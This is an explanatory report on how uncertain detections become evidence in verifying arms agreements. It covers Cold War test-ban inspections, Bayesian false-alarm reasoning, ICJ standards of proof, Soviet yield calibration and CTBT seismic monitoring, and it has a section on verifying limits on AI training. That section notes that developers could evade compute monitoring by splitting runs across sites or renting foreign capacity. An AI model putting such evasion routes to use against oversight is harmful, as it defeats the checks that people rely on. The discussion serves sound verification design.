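# Evidentiary standards for probabilistic detection in verifying international AI agreements

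## What it takes to turn an uncertain detection into evidence

Parties to an international agreement use verification to check that the others are keeping it. *Verification and Monitoring* (2023), a teaching module from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), uses the UN disarmament research institute's definition of verification as "the process of gathering and analyzing information to make a judgment" about compliance. Monitoring is only the data collection. Seismometers, air samplers and satellites can do that, but people have to make the judgement, and they seldom see a violation directly. More often they have a tremor, a trace of radioactive gas or a few missing kilograms of uranium, any of which might have an innocent cause.

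Negotiators have faced this difficulty since the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1950s. Proposals for international limits on training artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise it again, because an inspector at a data centre would often have to rely on signs such as the chips' power use to infer what they were computing.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year. The United States had suggested 20 in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Each government chose its figure by judging how much doubt it could accept.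 As Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026), neither figure came from a seismological calculation.

American records from that month support this. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), CIA director John McCone recorded that William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Official policy called for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be enough. At the White House twelve days later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the number of suspicious events at about 60 and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, gave a "sufficiently high probability" of foreclosing a significant test. McCone disagreed, arguing in a paper that accompanies the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) that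 the Soviets could spread a militarily useful series of tests over several locations and escape detection. By April, as the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) shows, McNamara favoured a ban and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, although all these officials served the same government and drew on the same seismology.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much room there was to disagree. Suppose a violator conducts five tests in a year, each indistinguishable from other suspicious tremors, and inspectors choose among 60 such events at random. Seven inspections then have a 47% chance of reaching at least one test site, and three have a 23% chance. If intelligence first cuts the list to 25 events, the chances rise to 84% and 50%, so three inspections with good intelligence do slightly better than seven without it. If the violator conducted only one test among the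 60 events, seven inspections would miss it almost nine times in ten. Real inspectors would not choose at random, and reaching the right place does not guarantee finding proof. Even with a more refined calculation, a government would still have to judge whether a 50% chance of exposure is enough to deter its rival.

The dispute over numbers also obscured a disagreement about procedure. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how the Western side wanted to settle how sites would be chosen, how large the search area would be and what equipment inspectors could use, while the Soviet side refused to discuss such details until the West accepted its quota. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records Foster telling the Soviet negotiators that a quota would be futile if other parts of the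 procedure could block the inspections.

The two sides also misunderstood each other. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered to settle for two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. The conversations took place without an interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev regarded anything above three as spying, and on 15 July he withdrew even his offer of two or three, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans but left underground testing legal.

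### How often an alarm is right

A monitoring system raises an alarm when a reading exceeds its *decision threshold*. Its *detection probability* is the chance that it raises an alarm when a violation of a given size occurs, so any stated probability has to specify the size. Foster estimated that the system offered in 1963 would detect explosions above one kiloton in granite, but only above ten to twenty kilotons in tuff, a soft volcanic rock.

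The *false-alarm rate* is the chance that the system raises an alarm when nothing prohibited happened, and it must be stated per unit, such as per decision or per year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a rate of 5% per decision in nuclear material accounting. A system that checked 50 sites every week would make 2,600 decisions a year, so at that rate it would raise about 130 false alarms even if every state complied.

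Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. The table gives an invented example in which readings from honest and cheating sites form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 3.3 standard deviations apart. Its last column assumes that one site in 100 cheats. This is the *base rate*, or how common violations are among the cases examined, before taking any measurements into account.

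| False-alarm rate per decision | Detection probability | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 85% |

At the strictest threshold, most alarms are correct, but two in five violations go undetected. Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operators need a better instrument or more evidence.

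The first row surprises many people, since a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms seems reliable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the result. In its odds form it reads:

odds of a violation after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the reading is if there was a violation than if there was none. Here an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19. With one site in 100 cheating, the odds of a violation are 1 to 99 before an alarm. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99 after it, a probability of about 16%. Equivalently, among 10,000 sites, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 that cheat and 495 of the 9,900 that are honest, so 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

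The rule also explains how two governments can accept the same reading and draw opposite conclusions. A government that thought cheating as likely as not before the alarm would now put the probability of cheating at 95%, while one that started from one in 100 would put it at 16%. Both have applied the rule correctly, but they disagree about the base rate, which the detector cannot measure and which past cases may be too few to establish.

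More independent evidence narrows the gap. If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, the sceptical government's probability rises from 16% to 78%, and a third alarm raises it to nearly 99%. This calculation is valid only if the detectors do not make their mistakes together. If two seismometers would misread the same unusual earthquake in the same way, the second alarm adds little evidence.

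All of this depends on *calibration*, which means testing an instrument or classifier on known cases so that its readings and stated probabilities match what happens. The 95% and 5% have to be estimated from such tests. For most prohibited acts, known cases are scarce, and sometimes only the suspected state can provide them. A violator trying to hide may also not behave like the test cases.

### From a reading to a response

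Even a well-calibrated alarm does not establish that a state has violated an agreement. In the history of arms control, reaching that finding has repeatedly involved four steps, usually taken by different people. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) describes a Syrian case that illustrates all four. The case concerns a building at al-Kibar that was destroyed in 2007.

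| Step | Who usually takes it | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: what did the instrument record? | Inspectors, station operators, intelligence agencies | The IAEA detected particles of chemically processed uranium |
| Technical finding: what probably caused it? | Analysts in an international body or a national laboratory | The IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared |
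| Compliance judgement: did the state break the agreement? | Governments, singly or on a governing board; occasionally a court | The US government judged Syria in violation of Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Response: what happens next? | Governments, the UN Security Council | The US and its partners pressed Syria at the IAEA's board and kept the case on the agenda |

The United States splits the work in a similar way at home. The intelligence agencies supply the factual evidence, and the State Department's arms control bureau leads the legal and policy work. The Director of National Intelligence must concur in the annual compliance report, and the State Department also consults the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, among others.

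A precise measurement does not always establish a breach. In October 2024 the IAEA estimated that Iran held 182.3 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, but the U.S. State Department accepted that producing enriched uranium does not by itself violate the treaty. It found Iran in violation because Iran had failed to answer the IAEA's questions about possible undeclared material and to hand over design information for new facilities. If an agreement obliges a state to explain anomalies, refusing to do so is itself a breach, and proving a refusal takes far less inference than proving a secret programme.

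### How sure states have to be

The *standard of proof* is how certain a decision-maker must be before treating an allegation as established. The most formal version for disputes between states comes from the International Court of Justice. One of the court's earliest cases depended almost entirely on inference. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and by Britain's count 44 men died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance or, failing that, that Albania had known about them.

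In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice treated these two charges differently. On connivance, a former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen crews loading mines onto two Yugoslav minesweepers a few days before the explosions, but the judges held that so grave a charge needed a "degree of certainty that has not been reached here". On knowledge, they allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", because a state's control of its territory often prevents its victim from obtaining direct proof. The inferences still had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

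Two naval officers appointed by the Court staged a trial on the coast to find out whether Albanian lookouts could have missed the minelaying. On a moonless night, a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long and low in the water, sailed past a lookout position while experts from both sides were present. The observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres, sighted it at 570 metres and could follow it out to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers must have passed within about 500 metres of the shore, and their work would have taken at least two hours. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The trial was effectively a calibration, because it tested observers against a known event under the conditions most favourable to concealment, with the accused state's own experts watching. "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities," the Soviet judge, Sergei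 Krylov, wrote in a dissent quoted in the legal commentary *Corfu Channel Case*.

The Court returned to the question in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. The judges required "fully conclusive" evidence for the charge of genocide itself, and a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent it. They found that Serbia had not committed genocide but had violated its duties to prevent it and to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal (Palassis, 2017). As in the Corfu case, the gravest charge failed and a lesser one succeeded, though the two charges against Serbia differed in law as well as in the proof they needed. In a later case over events in Croatia, the Court referred to a "reasonable" inference of genocidal intent. Gaja, in *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja*, understood the new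 wording to leave the standard unchanged.

Scholars disagree about how much these phrases mean. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) treats expressions such as "fully conclusive evidence" as variants of three familiar courtroom standards, among them proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bills, in a thesis surveying the Court's practice, finds a more flexible approach, in which judges require "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" proof of grave allegations but accept "sufficient" evidence elsewhere, adapting the requirement to the case within legal limits.

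Fact-finding missions use a lower standard. UN commissions of inquiry and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons commonly report "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, meaning that a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe it. These missions often cannot compel witnesses or reach the site in time, and their findings usually lead to further investigation before anyone imposes a penalty.

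In its compliance reports, the US State Department chooses its wording according to how certain it is of a breach. It reserves "violation" for cases in which the government has determined that a state broke a binding obligation. Where it has reason to suspect a breach but "factual or legal uncertainty remains", it writes of "compliance concerns". The wording can become firmer over time. In 2019 the department expressed "concerns" about Chinese activities related to nuclear testing. In February 2026 a senior US official said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct accusation of its kind.

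None of these formulas stands for a fixed probability, partly because the harm done by a wrong decision varies. Let F be the harm of accusing an innocent state and M the harm of letting a real violation pass. If those are the only harms that count, accusing does less expected harm than staying silent when the probability of a violation is above F ÷ (F + M). That threshold is 50% if the two harms are equal and 90% if a false accusation is nine times worse. F is very large for a court that may find a state responsible for genocide and small for an official deciding whether to send a questionnaire, and rival governments have little reason to agree on M.

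A judge would also have no agreed base rate to start from. Some of the doubt is legal, and a likelihood ratio cannot measure whether an act falls under the words of the treaty. Negotiators can write a false-alarm rate into an agreement, since it is a property of the instrument and anyone can test it, but these problems would make it much harder to write in a probability of guilt.

### Limits on AI training

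An AI agreement would probably begin with training, the stage at which a model learns from data. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips. Daley works through a demanding example, in which the United States and China may carry out a training run above a set amount of computation only if it is declared in advance and monitored. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, describes computing power as promising to monitor because large data centres are physical and conspicuous, computation can be counted, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

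However, counting chips does not show how they are used, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Tamper-detecting meters could report a chip's energy use and its traffic with other chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that they cannot show what the chip is computing. Verifiers would have to infer that, probably with a *workload classifier*, a program that uses physical signals to estimate whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. Such programs miss some training runs and flag some innocent work. A developer could also split a run among several sites, or rent capacity in a country outside the agreement, so that no single reading looked suspicious.

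If chips reported securely on their own computations, verifiers would have less to infer, but the reports could not reveal undeclared chips. Experts disagree unusually widely about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The board cites estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

Daley says negotiators would have to settle how large an undeclared run the system must catch, with what probability, and how quickly. Speed matters more here than it did for underground explosions, because a developer who finishes a run can copy the model and keep it. Daley calls a detection after that point "information, not a warning". Raising a suspicion from 16% to 99% requires independent evidence, which takes time to collect. Inspectors would have less time under an AI agreement, so the first responses to an alarm, such as a request for records or a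 prompt visit, would have to be mild enough for states to accept even though the alarm is probably false.

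## Soviet test yields and the 150-kiloton limit: a dispute about calibration

During the 1980s the US government repeatedly told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably tested nuclear weapons above the agreed 150-kiloton limit. Seismic stations around the world had recorded the explosions clearly, and nobody doubted that they were nuclear tests, but the two governments disagreed about how to convert a seismic reading into a yield. American analysts had calibrated their conversion mainly in Nevada, where the rock absorbs much more of the signal than the rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

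### A limit without calibration data

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT, or about ten Hiroshima bombs). A diplomat who took part recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the negotiators drafted the treaty in about three weeks and had it printed with a blank space for the limit. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think Washington chose 150 mainly to protect its own weapons programme.

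Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. The Soviet side had raised the idea in the spring of 1974, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The negotiators also knew that seismic readings needed local calibration. Under the original protocol, which FAS reproduces, each side would disclose the yield, time, depth and coordinates of two tests from every geophysically distinct testing area. The yields had to be as near the limit as possible and at least a tenth of it.

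The two governments had to exchange this data only once the treaty was ratified. President Jimmy Carter set the treaty aside to pursue a complete test ban, and in the 1980s senators hesitated to approve the treaty partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. Ratification would have provided the data to improve those measurements. Both governments had promised in 1976 to observe the limit even without ratification, and for the next 12 years American analysts judged Soviet compliance without the data.

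### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass through the Earth's interior and are the first to reach distant stations. Analysts measure the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds and divide it by the wave's period. They take the base-10 logarithm of the result, add a correction for distance and average the answers from many stations. This gives the explosion's magnitude. They then convert it to a yield with a formula of the form:

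magnitude = a + b × log(yield)

To find a and b, analysts fit a line to data from explosions of known yield. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains why the resulting formula did not work for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Semipalatinsk lies on old, cold, stable rock that transmits the wave strongly, so an explosion there produces a larger magnitude than one of equal yield in Nevada.

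The effect on yield estimates is large because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. A formula that seismologists have used for Semipalatinsk has an intercept (a) of 4.45 and a slope (b) of 0.75. For a magnitude of 6.1, subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.2, and 10 to the power 2.2 is about 158 kilotons, close to the legal limit of 150. If the intercept is 0.35 lower, to represent a site that absorbs more of the signal, the same magnitude gives about 460 kilotons, roughly three times the limit.

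American scientists had seen this effect before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits seismic waves well. Using the Nevada formula, the estimated yield was 300 kilotons.

Seismologists could estimate the error without knowing any Soviet yields. Explosions also produce surface waves, which travel near the top of the Earth and largely avoid the hot mantle. For explosions with the same surface-wave magnitude, P-wave magnitudes were 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than at the Soviet sites. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States were also evidence of a hot mantle. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that most of this evidence was indirect, but the methods agreed.

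### "Likely" violations

When the treaty's limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that the formula needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions. With the coefficients above, applying only half of a 0.35 correction would make a 158-kiloton test look like about 270 kilotons.

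A government may reasonably prefer a false alarm to a missed violation. It can act on that preference by lowering its decision threshold, a choice others can see and dispute. The panel instead built the preference into the formula, so more senior officials received inflated yields that they could easily mistake for neutral measurements.

Critics on the other side thought that even this correction was too generous. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in 1984, accused the Carter administration of adopting it to avoid challenging Moscow. Tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons now counted as compliant. LONGSHOT had exposed the problem nine years before the treaty was signed, although the correction did look convenient, since it came soon after the protests and favoured the accused state.

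In a January 1984 message to Congress, President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations with varying degrees of certainty (Reagan Library, 1984). He said it was "violating" the ban on chemical weapons, had "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences, had "probably" violated a limit on new missile types, and was "likely to have violated" the testing limit. A reader could not easily tell whether "likely" was weaker than "probably". Reagan reaffirmed the finding on testing in a February 1985 message (Reagan Library, 1985), and his administration was still calling the tests a likely violation in 1988.

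That June a House committee asked William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, to explain the reasoning. He replied that the United States called a violation likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt". His answer treated the weakness of the instrument as evidence against the Soviet Union. If an instrument cannot distinguish compliance from cheating, its readings have a likelihood ratio close to one and should barely change the odds of a violation.

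The administration's supporters had two more specific arguments. The first was that several explosions at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan, had much larger magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. This argument depends entirely on the correction for geology. The second was that the largest Soviet explosions there had grown markedly after the treaty's first two years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, this growth has innocent explanations, since the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya.

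Academic and government seismologists recalculated the yields in response. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), Sykes, a Columbia University seismologist, concluded that American estimates had generally been too high and that the Soviet Union was complying. Using a correction of 0.35, Sykes and colleagues calculated from P waves that the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 had yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. Including surface waves where available lowered the average to 150 and the maximum to 161. Evernden and Marsh (1987), of the US Geological Survey and Argonne National Laboratory, also attributed the difference in magnitudes to the crust and upper mantle.

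Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached a similar conclusion. Milo Nordyke, who led its verification programme, told senators in February 1987 that the statistical pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. His testimony is especially telling because Livermore designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to make tighter testing limits look feasible.

Government panels kept recommending a larger correction to the US formula, and the government increased it several times over the decade. It kept the formula's constants classified, so outside scientists could not check them directly. In a February 1990 report, George Bush's administration dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit, but it did not withdraw the earlier charges.

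### Random scatter and systematic bias

Officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within a "factor of two". This means that for a test with a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Both random and systematic errors contribute to this range.

Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, so averaging reduces it. Magnitudes from single stations typically have a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 units before analysts correct for conditions at each station. If 25 stations make independent errors of 0.3, the error in their average is 0.3 ÷ √25, or 0.06, which changes the estimated yield by about 20%. Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction, so adding stations makes the estimate look more precise without removing the error. The waves reaching all 25 stations started out through the same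 mantle beneath the test site, so an error of 0.35 in the intercept remains after averaging and nearly triples the estimated yield.

Even an unbiased formula will estimate some legal tests as above the limit. The table gives the chance that a single estimate exceeds 150 kilotons if the whole factor-of-two uncertainty is random. The last column adds the systematic error that remains when analysts apply only half of a 0.35 correction.

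| True yield | Chance of a reading above 150 kt, unbiased formula | Chance of a reading above 150 kt, half the correction missing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 94% |
| 125 kt | 30% | 85% |
| 100 kt | 12% | 65% |
| 75 kt | 2% | 33% |

A state that conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would therefore expect about ten readings above the limit, even with an unbiased formula. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 would be measured at 225 kilotons or more. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about ten had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number appeared to break the limit. The comparison shows that the high Soviet readings were no more suspicious than the American ones. It does not prove that every Soviet test was legal, since a reading of 160 could come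 from a test of 150 or 170.

The office suggested that it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred, just as police do not ticket a driver whose radar reading is slightly above the speed limit. If yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, a threshold of 190 kilotons would still flag about a quarter of tests conducted at the legal limit of 150. If the uncertainty fell to a factor of 1.3, it would flag about 4%.

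In 1987 Robert Barker, a Pentagon official, gave senators a more alarming account. He said that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. In fact, the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 kilotons or less was under one in 40. For three such tests in a row, it was about one in 64,000. A country that cheated could not rely on random error to hide a 300-kiloton test, because the error might just as easily make the test look like 450 kilotons.

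Barker's stronger argument was that most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range, so even an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons could be militarily useful. The Soviet Union would have the best chance of getting away with such tests if the American formula systematically underestimated Soviet yields and Moscow knew it. But the evidence suggested that the formula overestimated them.

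The US government had also changed its standard for acceptable accuracy. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of two adequate, because they thought that a sustained programme of large tests would be noticed and that a single large test would bring little advantage. By the late 1980s the government was asking for a factor of 1.3, the same accuracy it claimed for the new method it wanted the Soviet Union to accept.

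### Measuring at the test site

In the new method, called CORRTEX, technicians lowered an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one containing the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom upwards and short-circuited it. The technicians calculated the shock wave's speed, which is greater for larger explosions, by timing how quickly the intact part of the cable shortened. They then obtained the yield by fitting a formula to a few milliseconds of data.

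Officials described this method as a direct measurement, but it also inferred yield from the movement of rock and needed its own calibration. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the explosion changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which time window of data was used. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, van der Vink and Paine report that one window gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a narrower window chosen from past experience gave 60. The accuracy claimed for Soviet sites was based on four experiments in Nevada with the cable in a separate hole.

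CORRTEX was also intrusive. Foreign technicians would spend about ten weeks at the site before each test and would have to examine the canister holding the device, which might reveal design secrets. The method worked only on explosions announced in advance, so it could not detect secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could match CORRTEX's factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site had been calibrated. It proposed using CORRTEX for the calibration shots and then relying on seismology.

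Reagan administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave the House committee no technical evidence when it asked. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX for its limitations, because discussing it would delay a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine agree with his account of the motive, though neither was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site.

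### The Joint Verification Experiment

Calibration by disclosure is obviously vulnerable to false declarations, since the suspected state reports the yields. If the Soviet Union had declared a 150-kiloton calibration test to be 100 kilotons, analysts would have adjusted their formula to match, and a later test of 225 kilotons would have appeared to be within the limit. The original protocol gave neither side a way to check the declared yields, so many experts doubted their value.

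In August and September 1988 the two governments dealt with this problem by measuring explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while US officials insisted that the yield was below it. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet instruments far from Nevada had measured 140 kilotons, using the seismic methods that the US government considered unreliable. If 140 was right, CORRTEX had performed within its stated accuracy, and its reading was the kind of false alarm that the US government had been treating as evidence against the Soviet Union.

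The Soviet test took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres of the site and estimated 118 kilotons. They measured Lg waves, which travel through the crust, and converted the measurements to a yield with a formula from Nevada. That formula gave a similar answer in Kazakhstan, probably because Lg waves mostly avoid the hot mantle that had distorted the P-wave comparison.

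The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests as part of the ratification process. The US government refused to publish them, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said that his government had no objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control sued for the data without success. Meanwhile, a Soviet journal published yields for many earlier explosions. A seismic array in Norway had recorded usable Lg waves from four of these, and all four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small and the yields were Soviet figures, but scientists outside government could repeat this check.

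In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols to replace the originals, according to FAS. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, the new rules provided for seismic monitoring and on-site yield measurement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier.

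## Seismic monitoring under the nuclear test ban

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit concerned the size of explosions that both sides agreed were nuclear tests. Under a complete ban, any nuclear explosion is a violation, however small, so analysts have to pick out a possible test from the earthquakes and mining blasts that seismic stations record every day. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) divides this work between an international organisation, which collects the measurements and lists the events that caused them, and the member states, which each decide for themselves whether any of those events was a nuclear test.

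### Shared methods before a treaty

Much of the seismic monitoring system is older than the treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed, to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They had no mandate to negotiate a ban or judge whether anyone had broken one, and they kept meeting after the American, British and Soviet governments let their own test-ban talks lapse in 1980.

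The group tested its ideas in three joint trials. In late 1984, stations in more than 30 countries sent one another short summaries of their readings, such as arrival times and amplitudes, over the telecommunications network that weather services use. In 1991 the participants also exchanged recorded waveforms, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington compiled lists of events from them. Reconciling the four centres' work took a great deal of manual effort. For the last trial, which began in January 1995, the group switched to a single centre near Washington. A core set of stations sent it recordings continuously, and other stations supplied data on request. Negotiators, who were drafting the treaty by then, adopted this design.

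Data sharing had come last with the 150-kiloton limit. For the test ban, scientists from many of the countries concerned ran a working network and found many of its faults before their governments had to rely on it.

The International Monitoring System (IMS) grew out of the trials. Negotiators compared possible designs by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012) is a manual chapter written mostly by data-centre staff at the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to run the treaty. It describes 50 primary seismic stations, which transmit data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. Another 11 stations pick up sound in the oceans, 60 pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. By June 2025, 301 of the 321 stations were in place, according to the CTBTO's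 *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

### From a ground movement to a listed event

The ground at a seismic station is always moving, so a computer detects signals by continuously dividing the average amplitude over a short window, typically about a second, by the average over a much longer one. If the ratio passes a fixed threshold, the computer logs an *arrival*. This detector responds to any sudden increase in movement, whatever the shape of the waveform. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers this both its strength and its weakness, because it works for unfamiliar signals but ignores much of the information in the waveform.

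The software then measures when the wave arrived, how large it was, which direction it came from and its *slowness*, which depends on how steeply it rose through the Earth. Steeper waves have usually travelled further, so direction and slowness give a rough location from one station. Many primary stations are arrays of seismometers, which measure direction better and can detect weaker signals. In theory, an array of 16 is four times as sensitive as a single seismometer.

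Because the detection threshold is low, most arrivals are unrelated to any event of interest. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) puts the share of false detections at up to 90%. In one week in March 2009, about 120 stations logged roughly 120,000 arrivals, from which human analysts identified 832 events.

The next step, *association*, is to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same source. The data centre's long-standing program, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into a grid. For each cell, it searches for arrivals whose timing, direction and slowness fit an event there. It then adjusts the location to minimise the difference between predicted and observed arrival times.

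The program produces three successive lists, about one, four and six hours after the recordings. The centre uses the first to decide which auxiliary stations to ask for data, and the later lists include those data and the slower signals that travel through the air. Analysts then review every event on the third list to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. They delete spurious events, correct arrival times, separate events the software merged and search for ones it missed. The centre currently aims to publish the bulletin within ten days, and the target will fall to 48 hours once the treaty is in force. Preliminary results can come sooner. According to the CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*, member states had the location, time, depth and magnitude of North Korea's declared tests within two hours.

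Analysts heavily revise the automatic system's list of events. Arora and colleagues found that the system missed nearly a third of events in the relevant magnitude range and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. Kitov estimates that only about 60% of the events in the final bulletin began as entries in the automatic list.

That false-alarm rate would be intolerable in an accusation, but at this stage a false event takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed event may never be noticed. When the centre's staff tuned newer software, they treated a false event as one-tenth as bad as a missed one. With those weights, it is worth showing an analyst any event with more than a 9% chance of being real.

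### Three stations or no event

To enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, an event must satisfy the *event definition criteria*. At least three primary stations must have detected it, and the arrival times, directions and slownesses that support it must have a total weight of at least 4.6 under a fixed scoring scheme. Analysts save real events that don't meet these criteria in a separate, longer list.

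The criteria guard against mistaking unrelated signals for a single event. If the depth is fixed at the surface, three arrival times are just enough to calculate an event's latitude, longitude and time of origin, so software can often fit three unrelated signals to some point on the globe. Measurements of direction and slowness can show that such a fit is false. In March 2009, each station recorded a signal about every ten minutes, so the chance of an unrelated signal arriving in a given ten-second window was about one in 60. Each additional station required to match would therefore have made a coincidence about 60 times less likely.

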